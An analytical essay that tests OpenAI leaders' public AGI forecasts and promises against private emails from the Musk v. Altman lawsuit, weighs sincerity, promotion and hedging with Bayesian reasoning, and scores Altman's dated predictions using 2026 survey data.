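Altman answered that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, while start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects should keep room to work. OpenAI's request to exempt smaller developers counts in favour of the threshold, because a company that only wanted to shut out small rivals would ask for licences for everyone. Marcus, who was not an ally of Altman's, said he fully agreed with him about the perils of an agency and added regulatory capture to the list, though he also wanted a new agency.

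The exemption for existing products is harder to defend. Marcus proposed a safety review before a company releases a system to about 100 million people, even if the system is far from superintelligence. He was worried about bad medical advice, election lies and manipulation, which GPT-4 could already cause. At the hearing, Altman acknowledged these risks and supported independent audits and disclosure rules. Senators spent much of the hearing saying that society's usual approaches to internet technology had worked badly for social media. Six days later, OpenAI argued that those approaches seemed appropriate for existing systems.

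## Checking the public documents against private emails and testimony

OpenAI's leaders wrote all four documents for the public, but a lawsuit now lets readers compare them with what the same people wrote in private. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission, and both sides released emails from the company's early years. More came out at the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

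A private message that makes the same claim as a public document is evidence that the public claim was sincere. When the two differ, a bolder public claim suggests exaggeration, and a bolder private one suggests that the speaker withheld part of what he expected. For example, Altman would have been exaggerating if he had told the public that AGI was five years away and colleagues that it was ten.

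Most of the useful messages went to Musk, who was OpenAI's main funder at the start, according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He also feared that Google would build AGI first. Anyone who wanted his money had a reason to make AGI sound near and expensive, so the emails are most useful where they make claims that would not have helped persuade him to fund OpenAI.

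### Whether anyone could stop AI

On 25 May 2015, more than six months before OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran, might "start a Manhattan Project for AI", as quoted by Tech Emails, an online collection of technology executives' correspondence.

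This matches what he later told the public. He called the AI revolution "unstoppable" in 2021, and in May 2023 he and his co-authors argued that stopping superintelligence might take global surveillance and could still fail. He already held this belief in 2015, before he had a company to defend, but it was also his main argument for the project he was proposing at the time.

The private messages are more competitive than the public documents. In June 2015, Altman wrote that the new laboratory's mission would be to "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. The Verge's *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026) lists this exchange as Exhibit No. 5. In the Charter, by contrast, OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped somebody else succeed. Sutskever still wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" in July 2017,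 though OpenAI's aims may have softened over the three years between Altman's message and the Charter.

The emails also show that OpenAI's interest in government involvement predated ChatGPT. Altman promised in May 2015 to "aggressively support" regulation, though a month later he advised holding back a letter on the subject until the laboratory was under way. In July 2017, Brockman emailed Musk a three-stage plan, which OpenAI (2024) published in December 2024. OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company that also made hardware, and finally a "Government project (when: ??)". Brockman raised this idea nearly six years before the signatories suggested a joint project in May 2023.

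### What Altman and Sutskever wrote about openness

In February 2023, OpenAI said it had been wrong about openness and had "pivoted from thinking we should release everything". The private record contradicts the claim that it started out with that view. In June 2015, Altman expected an "ongoing conversation" about what to publish and what to keep back. That November, he told Musk the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

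Sutskever was even plainer on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch. He was answering an article which argued that if AI advanced very suddenly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. Sutskever agreed that it would make sense "to start being less open" as AI came closer. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. It was "totally OK to not share the science", he wrote, and Musk replied, "Yup."

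The Charter's forecast that OpenAI would publish less was therefore sincere, and OpenAI's leaders had already held that view for more than two years. The 2023 confession is misleading because it describes a change of mind that Altman and Sutskever, at least, never needed to make. Altman may have been thinking of OpenAI's public image or of the staff in general.

Sutskever also gave a reason for openness that does not appear in the Charter. He thought sharing everything was right in the short term "for recruitment purposes", whereas the Charter presents published research as a public good. Brockman was willing to say publicly that OpenAI's openness might have limits. In March 2016, he proposed telling a Wired fact-checker that giving research away was best for now, but that OpenAI might later hold back something dangerous.

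### From missing ideas to missing computers

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". He said computers might also be too slow, but he couldn't tell. He wrote that large clusters of machines were worth having, but "they play a less important role" than the talented people who produce ideas.

By June 2017 Sutskever had almost reversed this. He now attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. In the past, he explained, a laboratory with many computers could run more experiments than its rivals, but it could not make any single experiment much bigger. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors, so they could run an experiment 100 times as large in about the same time. The smallest competitive cluster had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100, and Sutskever wanted ten times as many graphics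 processors within two months. Each of OpenAI's experiments on a simplified, one-on-one version of Dota 2 was already using more than 1,000 processor cores.

These emails support the footnote in "Planning for AGI and beyond" saying that OpenAI's founders had not expected scaling to matter so much. They fit less well with Altman's later recollection that a belief in scale was one of his reasons for founding the company. OpenAI now dates the discovery to "early 2017", but the first email it cites as evidence is from 12 June.

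In the other footnote to the February 2023 post, OpenAI recalled that it had once imagined AGI emerging from competing reinforcement-learning agents. Sutskever told Musk the same thing in 2017, in a passage headed "Self play as a key path to AGI". He thought self-play was "magical" because the agents always face opponents of their own level. Whenever one improves, the others have to improve to beat it, so the task never becomes too easy. The rules can be simple even if the best strategy is immensely complicated, which is how one gets "something out of nothing". In January 2018, Brockman still called self-play a "credible path".

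The Charter came out less than three months later, in April 2018, and doesn't mention self-play, even though it was then OpenAI's preferred route to AGI. The omission was lucky, because the preferred route soon changed. Altman's December 2018 update for Musk covered Dota 2 and robot hands before reporting "fast progress on language". He hoped that OpenAI would have short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the following year. A chatbot was therefore among OpenAI's goals nearly four years before ChatGPT, though it wasn't the main one.

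### The dates and costs that Musk heard

The most specific forecast in the archive is in an email on "The business of building AGI" that Sutskever sent to Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017. He expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four to five years. He thought that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment could use so much computing power that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". That depended on having the right algorithm, which he thought would take two to four more years of experiments to find. Added together, these periods put the earliest date for AGI between July 2023 and July 2025.

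He also thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". OpenAI had 600 GPUs at the time, and he wanted 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million. His only guidance about later years was that spending would have to grow exponentially. If OpenAI had spent $12 million on hardware in the first year and tripled that amount every year, the total would have been

$12 million × (3⁶ − 1) ÷ 2 = $4.4 billion after six years

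$12 million × (3⁷ − 1) ÷ 2 = $13.1 billion after seven

If spending triples each year, the total passes $10 billion in the seventh year, between July 2023 and July 2024, so his date and budget are consistent with each other.

The Charter described this as a need for "substantial resources". OpenAI was sincere about the cost but gave the public much less information than it gave Musk. The emails also explain why OpenAI expected conflicts of interest. By August 2017, Brockman and Sutskever were discussing a first funding round of $200 million to $1 billion.

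In June 2018, Brockman gave Congress essentially the same argument about hardware that Sutskever had emailed to Musk a year earlier. Sutskever's tenfold annual growth comes to a factor of 100,000 over five years, and Brockman's comparison with phone batteries implied about 125,000. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Sutskever was writing about the speed of hardware and Brockman about the total computing power in the largest training runs.

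The public did not hear the dates that OpenAI's leaders gave in private. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that "AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years". Five months later he told Congress that the next five years were in a fog. The two statements are consistent, because "can" only means that AGI by 2028 was possible, but they would have left listeners with different impressions. The Charter is vaguer still, calling the timeline "uncertain". On 23 April, two weeks after OpenAI published it, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about the company, passed on news from Altman that the Dota 2 system was improving so sharply that people inside OpenAI apparently worried AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

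In the July email, Sutskever also predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would consistently win programming competitions. He promised to "completely solve" adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool an AI system) by the end of August, but researchers were still working on that problem years later. He evidently wrote this way about everything, so his date for AGI is weak evidence of what he actually expected.

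In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman, admitting that they had been careless about who would control AGI. "Because it seemed so hubristic," they wrote, "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success." They were then negotiating the creation of a company whose purpose was to build AGI. They seem to have believed in AGI enough to plan a budget for it, but to have only just begun treating it as something that would actually happen to them. They now feared that Musk or Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". The same fear appears in milder language in the Charter's promise not to "unduly concentrate power".

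On safety, Brockman was more optimistic in private than OpenAI was in public. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. He was asking Musk to support a huge expansion, so the optimism may have been partly salesmanship. Ten weeks later, OpenAI warned in the Charter that a race might leave no time for adequate precautions. The Charter's caution has proved more accurate than Brockman's forecast, since in 2023, two years after his deadline, OpenAI gave itself four more years to solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence.

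### The Charter draft

Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April 2018, a week before publication, and Musk replied "Sounds fine" within an hour. The draft is almost identical to the text OpenAI published.

| Passage | Draft | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | "most economically-valuable creative work" | "most economically valuable work" |
| Conflicts of interest | "assiduously act to minimize" | "diligently act to minimize" |
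| Opening | Begins with the mission | Has a preamble, which says the timeline "remains uncertain" |
| Style | "2 years", "case by case" | "two years", "case-by-case" |

All the other sentences are the same, including the assist clause, which differs only in spelling and punctuation. OpenAI neither softened nor strengthened its promises in the public version.

The preamble's absence is probably less significant than it looks. The copy Jack Clark gave Congress later that month also began with the mission, so OpenAI may have written the preamble as an introduction for its website and never regarded it as part of the Charter. But the Charter's only remark about when AGI might arrive is in the preamble, so it was not in the text that Musk approved.

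The word "creative" matters more. The Next Web quoted the definition without it on 10 April, so OpenAI deleted it during the last week of drafting. Suppose creative work makes up a fifth of all economically valuable work. Under the draft, a system that outperformed people at 60% of creative work and nothing else would have been AGI, even though that is only 12% of valuable work. A system that outperformed people at everything except creative work would be AGI only under the published definition.

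Deleting "creative" therefore made AGI easier to reach if machines master creative work last, and harder if they master it first. Altman recalled in 2022 that people used to expect creative work to come last, but by then he had begun to think it would come first. OpenAI has not explained the deletion, and its drafters may have found the shorter phrase clearer.

The draft also helps explain Brockman's answer when Congressman Weber asked him that June what the phrase meant. He began with "very high intellectual work", which is close to the wording OpenAI had deleted. The definition shifted again in March 2019, when *The OpenAI Mission*, by Brockman and Sutskever, referred to "automated systems" instead of the Charter's "highly autonomous" ones. That is a lower standard, since an automated system may still need someone to direct it, but Brockman and Sutskever were probably paraphrasing from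 memory.

Brockman expressed the idea behind the assist clause privately to Musk in January 2018, before the draft existed. He told Musk that it doesn't matter who wins "if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". This is good evidence that the clause was sincere, because Musk did not want to hear that OpenAI would offer to give way to Google. However, Brockman listed the idea under "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, and wrote that OpenAI needed to "communicate" this outlook. He seems to have both believed in the principle and valued it as publicity.

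### What the staff expected in 2020

The emails record the views of only a few founders. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Karen Hao, MIT Technology Review, 2020) reported that employees across the laboratory voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Half of them bet that it was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035.

The vote was an informal office game. Hao wrote that the staff mostly saw it as a fun way to bond and that their estimates differed widely. She did not report how many people voted or which definition of AGI they used. But nobody was using the vote to raise money, which gives it one advantage over the emails.

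| When | Who | What they expected | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Sutskever, to Musk | "an actual chance" of AGI, then time to find the algorithm | 2023 to 2025 at the earliest |
| January 2018 | Brockman, to Musk | AGI "can really happen" within ten years | By 2028 |
| February 2020 | Half of OpenAI's staff | AGI likely within 15 years | By 2035 |
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, in public | AI beyond expert level in most domains "conceivable" within ten years | By 2033 |

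The vote makes the May 2023 post look restrained. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, a median estimate of 15 years implies a 37% chance that it arrives within ten, which most people would call much more than "conceivable". The median employee of early 2020, before GPT-3, could therefore have agreed with the 2023 sentence without becoming any more optimistic. OpenAI may have published a ten-year period because of ChatGPT, but its staff had been thinking in such terms for at least three years.

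The vote also shows that the assist clause's trigger seemed far away. On the same assumption, a 15-year median implies about a 9% chance of AGI within two years, while the clause requires more than 50%.

Hao's article placed OpenAI almost exclusively in the camp that thought all the techniques needed for AGI already existed and only had to be scaled up and assembled. The other camp thought AGI would need an entirely new paradigm. Statements by OpenAI's leaders were more qualified. In 2017, Sutskever told Musk that "several key ideas" were missing, though he was confident that researchers with enough hardware would find them. Altman told GovAI's seminar in 2022 that current techniques would not scale without new ideas. Hao was describing OpenAI's research strategy, and a laboratory can focus on scaling while expecting to need more than that.

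### What the trial added

The trial produced little new evidence about when OpenAI expected AGI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, and she tried to keep them from dwelling on the subject. AP reported that Musk still testified, in 2026, that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. He owned a competing AI company by then, and his testimony does not show what he or OpenAI believed a decade earlier.

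Testimony about cost was more useful. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, explained why his company had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. According to WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), OpenAI told Microsoft that its systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing power. Scott recalled that most people at Microsoft were "very skeptical" because this was before ChatGPT. His account matches the 2017 emails and OpenAI's public statement in 2019 that it needed billions. It also shows that most people even at the company paying for OpenAI's work did not share its confidence in scaling.

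Scott was remembering conversations from years before, after the bet had succeeded. Brockman's evidence had a different weakness, since his own diary was an exhibit. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that he testified the entries expressed frustration and were not a plan, and that Musk's lawyer asked how often he had rehearsed that explanation. Both sides quoted the diary selectively. Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported that Musk's lawyer accused Brockman of inventing an account of discussions about removing Musk. OpenAI's lawyer then read two sentences from the same diary entry that mentioned a decision to "fire Elon".

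KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, on the grounds that Musk had sued too late, and that Musk said he would appeal. The jurors did not rule on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the mission, let alone on whether they had believed what they wrote about AGI.

The emails have similar limits. OpenAI published its selection to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company, and Musk's lawyers chose theirs to show that he had been deceived. Neither side was trying to document forecasts. Black bars cover parts of many messages, including a passage in the middle of Altman's remarks about language models in December 2018. The wording isn't always certain either. The court's copy of the September 2017 letter has "given the non-solicit agreement" where OpenAI's has "even the non-solicit agreement".

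The writers also left things out on purpose. In that December 2018 update, Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware, the two subjects on which private figures would be most useful, but told Musk he "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

The biggest gap is that most of the messages date from 2015 to early 2019. They are useful for checking the Charter but not "Moore's Law for Everything", and for checking the 2023 posts only where those discuss earlier years. One exception is from 23 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT came out. Musk had complained that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch", and Altman replied that the company had needed so much capital that it saw no alternative to changing its structure. He gave the public the same explanation four months later, in the second footnote of "Planning for AGI and beyond".

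## Allowing for the authors' motives

The released emails barely cover the texts of 2021 and 2023, so readers have to judge OpenAI's honesty in them mainly from the wording, what the company stood to gain, and how it behaved. Its leaders may have written what they expected (the sincerity reading). They may have written whatever would attract investors, recruits and friendly regulators (the promotion reading). Or they may have chosen wording that no outcome could prove wrong (the hedging reading). These readings can overlap, since a founder may believe a forecast and also publish it to raise money.

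### The case for sincerity

OpenAI's leaders expressed the main ideas before they had anything to sell, as Altman's 2015 emails to Musk in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show. The ideas also affected how OpenAI paid its employees and what it agreed with Microsoft. The Next Web (2020), summarising Karen Hao's article, reported that employees' pay depended on how well they adhered to the Charter, which would be odd if the Charter were meant only for outsiders. Willison (2026) traces a clause in the Microsoft agreement that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. OpenAI would have had little reason to bargain for this clause if it had regarded AGI as a slogan.

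Even hostile writers tend to accept that OpenAI's leaders were sincere. Dave Karpf, who thought Altman's 2021 essay was a mess, wrote that Altman might be Silicon Valley's "most fervent believer". Hao found OpenAI obsessed with its image but, according to The Next Web, did not dismiss its humanitarian mission.

Money can influence what sincere people believe. Investors like founders who sound certain, and it is easier to sound certain if you are. The people who end up running AI companies are therefore probably more confident than the evidence warrants, even if none of them is lying.

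### The case for promotion

Karpf made the fullest case against the 2021 essay in *Let's tap the brakes on this A.I. hype-train*, a few months before ChatGPT came out. He noticed that Altman measured progress by comparing 2021 with 15 years earlier, before smartphones. If Altman had gone back only ten years, readers would have found a familiar world of iPhones, Amazon, Google and Facebook. Karpf had studied the archive of *Wired* magazine and thought change had slowed markedly after about 2010.

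Karpf also thought Altman chose housing, healthcare and education because they were expensive, not because AI could make them cheap. He blamed zoning rules and rich buyers for house prices, and pointed out that professors' salaries had not risen along with tuition fees. If labour doesn't make these things expensive, replacing the workers won't lower prices much.

Karpf's best argument is about the word "unstoppable". OpenAI had trained its models on copyrighted material, and it was unclear whether this was legal. If nothing can stop AI, the law will have to adapt to it, which would be very profitable for OpenAI. Karpf recalled that the internet pioneer John Perry Barlow made a similar prediction about copyright in 1994, and that technology companies ended up adapting to the law instead. Karpf also quoted the journalist Cade Metz, who wrote that living as if the future had already arrived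 was "the best way of attracting attention, funding, and talent". Metz added that people in Silicon Valley knew this "either consciously or unconsciously", so he was not necessarily accusing them of deceit.

Some of this shows carelessness more than salesmanship, since a sincere believer could easily misunderstand the housing market. The essay also proposed an annual tax on large companies, which one would not expect from a chief executive who only wanted to be left alone, although Altman risked little by proposing a tax that no government was about to adopt. And a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a forecast false. Karpf himself wrote that GPT-3's only use so far was as material for articles about GPT-3, and later that year OpenAI turned a descendant of it into one of the fastest-growing products ever.

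OpenAI's warnings of danger could themselves be promotion, even though companies don't usually frighten their customers. Brian Chau, whom Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, argued that people would dismiss it as advertising if OpenAI called itself exciting and innovative, but that saying its products might take over the world conveys the same message while sounding self-critical. Alexander wasn't sure whether this was too cynical, since OpenAI had expressed concern about safety from the day it was founded. The early warnings are stronger evidence against a promotional motive than the later ones, because OpenAI had no product to advertise in 2015.

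In the October 2025 article *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport contrasted the 2021 essay with the company's conduct. OpenAI had released Sora, a new app for making and sharing short AI videos, and Altman planned to allow erotica in ChatGPT. Newport argued that a company that still expected its technology to run much of the economy would not be trying to "make a quick buck" in this way.

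But Newport thought that OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars on what it "hoped" would be the most consequential invention in modern history, and had then realised that it wasn't powerful enough. On this account, OpenAI's leaders had believed in the technology and later lost faith in it, which supports the view that they were sincere in 2021. The company's conduct is ambiguous too. Newport himself noted how expensive the videos were to make, which is hard to reconcile with a wish for quick profit, and a company that expected AGI to be very expensive would want new sources of income. In March 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that OpenAI was dropping the app, which used a lot of computing power, to concentrate its resources elsewhere.

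### The case for hedging

OpenAI's wording on timing in the Charter and both 2023 posts, from "uncertain" to "conceivable", would not be wrong whether AGI arrived in 2027, in 2060, or never.

OpenAI left itself similar room in the loosely worded assist clause. In 2026 Altman made "Adaptability" one of the company's five principles and wrote that OpenAI had to be prepared to update its positions. However, he also promised to be transparent about when, how and why its principles changed, and a company that only wanted to protect itself would not have made that promise.

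Uncertainty alone doesn't explain the hedging, because someone who is very unsure can still give a forecast that others can score, such as a 10% chance of AGI by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2040. OpenAI's staff voted on the date every year, so its leaders had estimates of this kind and chose not to publish any. They may have had a good reason, since a short official timeline could have encouraged rivals to race, but keeping the estimates private also meant that nobody could later show they had been wrong.

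The 2021 essay is hard to explain as hedging. In it, Altman made five-year predictions without qualifying them, perhaps because he was writing on his own website. Neither OpenAI nor its leaders took that risk in the other three texts.

### What a promise is worth if you don't trust the company

Alexander's comparison of "Planning for AGI and beyond" with an oil company's climate statement is about promises more than forecasts. He imagined ExxonMobil saying that it had listened to the leading environmentalists and would do everything they asked once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist might be touched, and then wonder whether there is a single moment when the threat becomes real, whether that moment has already passed, and why the company would keep pumping oil until then. Even honest executives would be tempted to keep waiting for final proof that never came.

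Alexander gave OpenAI more credit than his imaginary Exxon, because carbon emissions do harm all along, whereas AI may do little harm until it reaches some dangerous level. A company could therefore reasonably become careful later. But he objected that developing even harmless chatbots shortens the time left to prepare. The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which he thought was probably an overreaction. If the new date was right, safety researchers had lost 12 of their 20 years.

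He also tried to make the strongest case for OpenAI's approach. A careful company might hurry now to build a lead, then use that lead to work on safety when the systems became dangerous and there was more to learn from them. But he observed that rivals had matched OpenAI's models within months, so it had no lasting lead to use. The plan also required companies to start acting responsibly just when it would be most profitable not to.

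The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX a few months earlier had made Alexander more suspicious. Its founder had also published well-written statements about doing good, and many of its staff had been likeable and probably sincere. Alexander concluded that people who mean well may still never reach the part of their plan where they do good.

He nevertheless advised critics to "take the W" (accept the win). He thought some of the commitments were enforceable "in the court of public opinion" and others perhaps in real courts, and he set himself a reminder to check on them in March 2024. Later critics used OpenAI's words in this way. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman's statement that OpenAI's goal "isn't to be the ones to build it", along with the Charter, to argue that the company must obey its founding legal documents. Readers can use the quotation against Brockman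 without deciding whether he meant it.

When Akash shared Alexander's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person replied that people should read company blogs to learn what the companies planned, and not treat them as neutral opinions about AI.

### How much one sentence can tell us

A reader who is unsure whether OpenAI's leaders believed something can compare two probabilities: how likely they were to write the sentence if they believed it, and how likely if they didn't. Bayes' rule then gives

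odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance if they believed it ÷ chance if they didn't)

The probabilities in these examples are invented. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, that the signatories of the May 2023 post really expected AI to surpass experts within about ten years. The probability that they would publish the "conceivable" sentence might be 0.6 if they expected this, and 0.5 if they didn't but wanted an international agency or attention. Dividing 0.6 by 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.2, which moves the reader only from 50% to about 55%.

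A promise that would require a sacrifice can be much stronger evidence of sincerity. If sincere leaders would make it with probability 0.2 and insincere ones with probability 0.05, the ratio is 4, and a reader who started at 50% moves to 80%. The promise is strong evidence even if most sincere leaders would never make it, because insincere ones would make it much less often.

If a sentence is good publicity, insincere authors are more likely to write it, and the ratio falls toward 1. At 1, the sentence is not evidence for or against the authors' sincerity. Readers who learn that a forecast helped OpenAI raise money should therefore go back to what they thought before they read it, rather than conclude that it was a lie.

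OpenAI also can't turn a weak statement into strong evidence by repeating it. Ten independent statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would have a combined ratio of about 6.2 and would move a reader from 50% to 86%. But ten vague forecasts from the same executives, with the same reasons to make them, are far from independent and provide little more evidence than one.

### Was the assist clause costly in 2018?

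On its face, the assist clause is the largest sacrifice OpenAI offered in the four texts, because the company promised to give up a race it was trying to win. *Costly signaling* (2023), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives the usual test, which is that a pledge is credible when whoever makes it will be worse off for backing out.

A promise is good evidence of sincerity if making it would worry insincere people much more than sincere ones. Leaders who meant what they wrote in the Charter gave up almost nothing by including the clause about assisting another project, since they would consider their mission fulfilled if someone else built safe AGI with their help. The strength of the clause as evidence therefore depends on how much it would have worried a leader who secretly wanted OpenAI to win whatever the consequences.

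OpenAI's leaders probably gave up little by promising in the Charter to stand aside if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first. In April 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit without products or shareholders. Suppose its leaders saw a 10% chance that a rival would ever meet that condition, and an even chance that anybody could then hold them to the promise. Their expected loss would have been 5% of whatever they would lose by standing aside, and it would have come at some distant date. In return, they could immediately show recruits and lawmakers that OpenAI was unlike other laboratories.

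Microsoft seems to have made a similar calculation a year later. According to Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019 about letting OpenAI's board cut off their access to the technology once it could outsmart humans. They probably agreed so readily because they didn't expect to lose that access. The provision later became the subject of a hard negotiation.

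The clause had some drawbacks for OpenAI. Critics could quote it, and from 2019 the company had to ask investors to accept that the Charter came before their returns. If we leave the sincere figure at 0.2 but double the insincere one to 0.1, the ratio is 2 and the reader ends at 67%, well below 80%.

OpenAI had more to lose from the promise as it took on investors and then customers. The reference to it in February 2023 is somewhat better evidence than the original, because an insincere company would by then have had more reason to let people forget it. OpenAI would have had much more to lose if it had followed Alexander's suggestion and published the exact conditions that would trigger the promise, and what it would then do.

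### Admissions of error

People usually trust an admission because it seems to hurt whoever makes it. Suppose honest leaders would admit a purely embarrassing mistake with probability 0.1, and dishonest leaders with probability 0.02. Honest leaders are then five times as likely to make the admission, so a reader who initially thought it 50% likely to be true moves to 83%.

The admissions in the 2023 footnotes were partly embarrassing, but each also helped explain something OpenAI had good reason to defend. If the founders had underestimated scaling, they had an excuse for taking investors' money, and if they had been wrong about openness, they had one for keeping their research private. Suppose the chance of OpenAI making such an admission was 0.3 if it was true and 0.2 if it was false. The ratio is then only 1.5, and a reader who started at 50% confidence in the admission would reach 60%.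 This caution is justified, because the private emails support the admission about scaling but contradict the one about openness.

Alexander pointed out that OpenAI did not apologise for intensifying the race between AI developers or explain why it had done so. Such an admission would have gone against OpenAI's interests, so readers would have had good reason to believe it.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

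| Evidence | If sincere | If promotional | If hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates from the same months | Match the public text | Less confident than the public text | Much more specific than the public text |
| Statements to different audiences | Much the same | Boldest to investors and recruits | Vaguest where the public can check |
| Conduct when belief is expensive | OpenAI gives up revenue or delays a release | OpenAI follows the revenue | OpenAI uses an exit it had left itself |
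| Successive drafts | Few changes in confidence | Claims get bolder | Qualifications appear late |
| Response to a missed date | Admits and explains the miss | Announces a new date | Denies having made a prediction |

Some of this evidence exists for the early years. Brockman and Sutskever gave Musk dates for AGI that do not appear in the Charter, which suggests they were sincere about AGI and careful about what they published. For the later texts, the best available evidence is what OpenAI's leaders did.

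Explanations given after the event are much weaker evidence. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He was under oath, but he was also defending himself against a claim that he had helped to steal a charity, so he had reason to say this whether or not he had believed it at the time. A private estimate from early 2021 or the spring of 2023, with a probability and a date, would be far more useful.

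## Scoring the dated predictions in late 2026

Altman's prediction that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice reached its deadline on 16 March 2026. It is the only dated forecast in the four texts whose deadline has passed. Whether it came true depends on whether it means that ordinary people use AI for these things, that AI does them as well as professionals, or that AI practises law and medicine without supervision.

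### What a plain "will" is worth

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Altman gave no probability, but an unhedged "will" suggests something like 95%:

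(0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 if the forecast came true

(0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 if it didn't

Under this rule, forecasters who overstate their confidence get a worse expected score, even if they are usually right. Suppose Altman privately put the chance at 80%. His expected score would be 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025, or about 0.18, if he wrote "will", and 0.16 if he wrote "80% likely".

The score on a single prediction can't show whether someone forecasts well, because events correctly given a 95% chance still fail to happen one time in twenty.

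### Ordinary people using AI for law and medicine

KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Some 29% had asked about their physical health and 16% about their mental health. According to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), the sample was nationally representative, with 1,343 adults who answered online or by telephone between 24 February and 2 March, just before the deadline. Simple sampling error on the 32% is about 2.5 points either way.

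Other polls found somewhat lower figures. Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults from October to December 2025 and found that one in four used AI for health information (HealthDay, *One in Four Use AI for Health Information*, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and listed medical advice among the uses of chatbots. The Next Web (2026) gave Pew's figure for medical advice as 20% of chatbot users, who were 49% of the sample, though Pew seems to have meant 20% of all adults. Even on the lower interpretation, about 10% of American adults, or roughly 25 million people, were getting medical advice from a chatbot.

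OpenAI's own number is larger because it covers the world. The company reported that more than 40 million people a day turned to ChatGPT for health information (Axios, *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, 2026). But some of them wanted help understanding a medical bill or appealing an insurance denial, which isn't medical advice.

The evidence on legal documents is more limited. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* (2026), from the British legal charity JUSTICE, describes a survey of 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, so the sample may have been more comfortable with software than the general public. Seventy-seven participants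 shared their conversations. Local Government Lawyer reported that users commonly asked chatbots to explain legal jargon, draft complaints and check their own lawyers' advice.

Lawyers use AI much more than their clients do. *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (Penton, 2026) reported that 70% of law firm attorneys used AI at work at least once a week.

On this reading the forecast came true, and Altman's Brier score is 0.0025. The forecast was fairly easy, since websites that suggested a diagnosis from a list of symptoms already existed in 2021, and the score is not adjusted for difficulty. But such heavy use was not obvious in advance, as Dave Karpf's dismissal of GPT-3 in 2022 shows.

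### Professional skill and unsupervised practice

Polls can't show how good the advice is, partly because the people who use it often can't tell. In an earlier KFF poll, 56% of adults, including half of those who used AI, were not confident that they could tell whether information from a chatbot was true.

In a fair test, AI and professionals answer the same cases, and experts mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The result can still depend on what the markers count. Suppose an AI system is right in 90% of cases and doctors in 85%, but half of the system's mistakes are dangerous and only a tenth of the doctors' are. The system is more accurate, but it gives dangerous advice in 5% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the doctors. The result can also depend on who types the question, because a frightened patient may leave out a symptom that a written test case would include.

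A reader who has followed the trials in medicine and law may therefore give this reading a probability, *r*, instead of calling it true or false. Altman's expected score is then 0.9025 − 0.9*r*. For this to be better than the score of someone who said 50%, *r* must be above about 73%.

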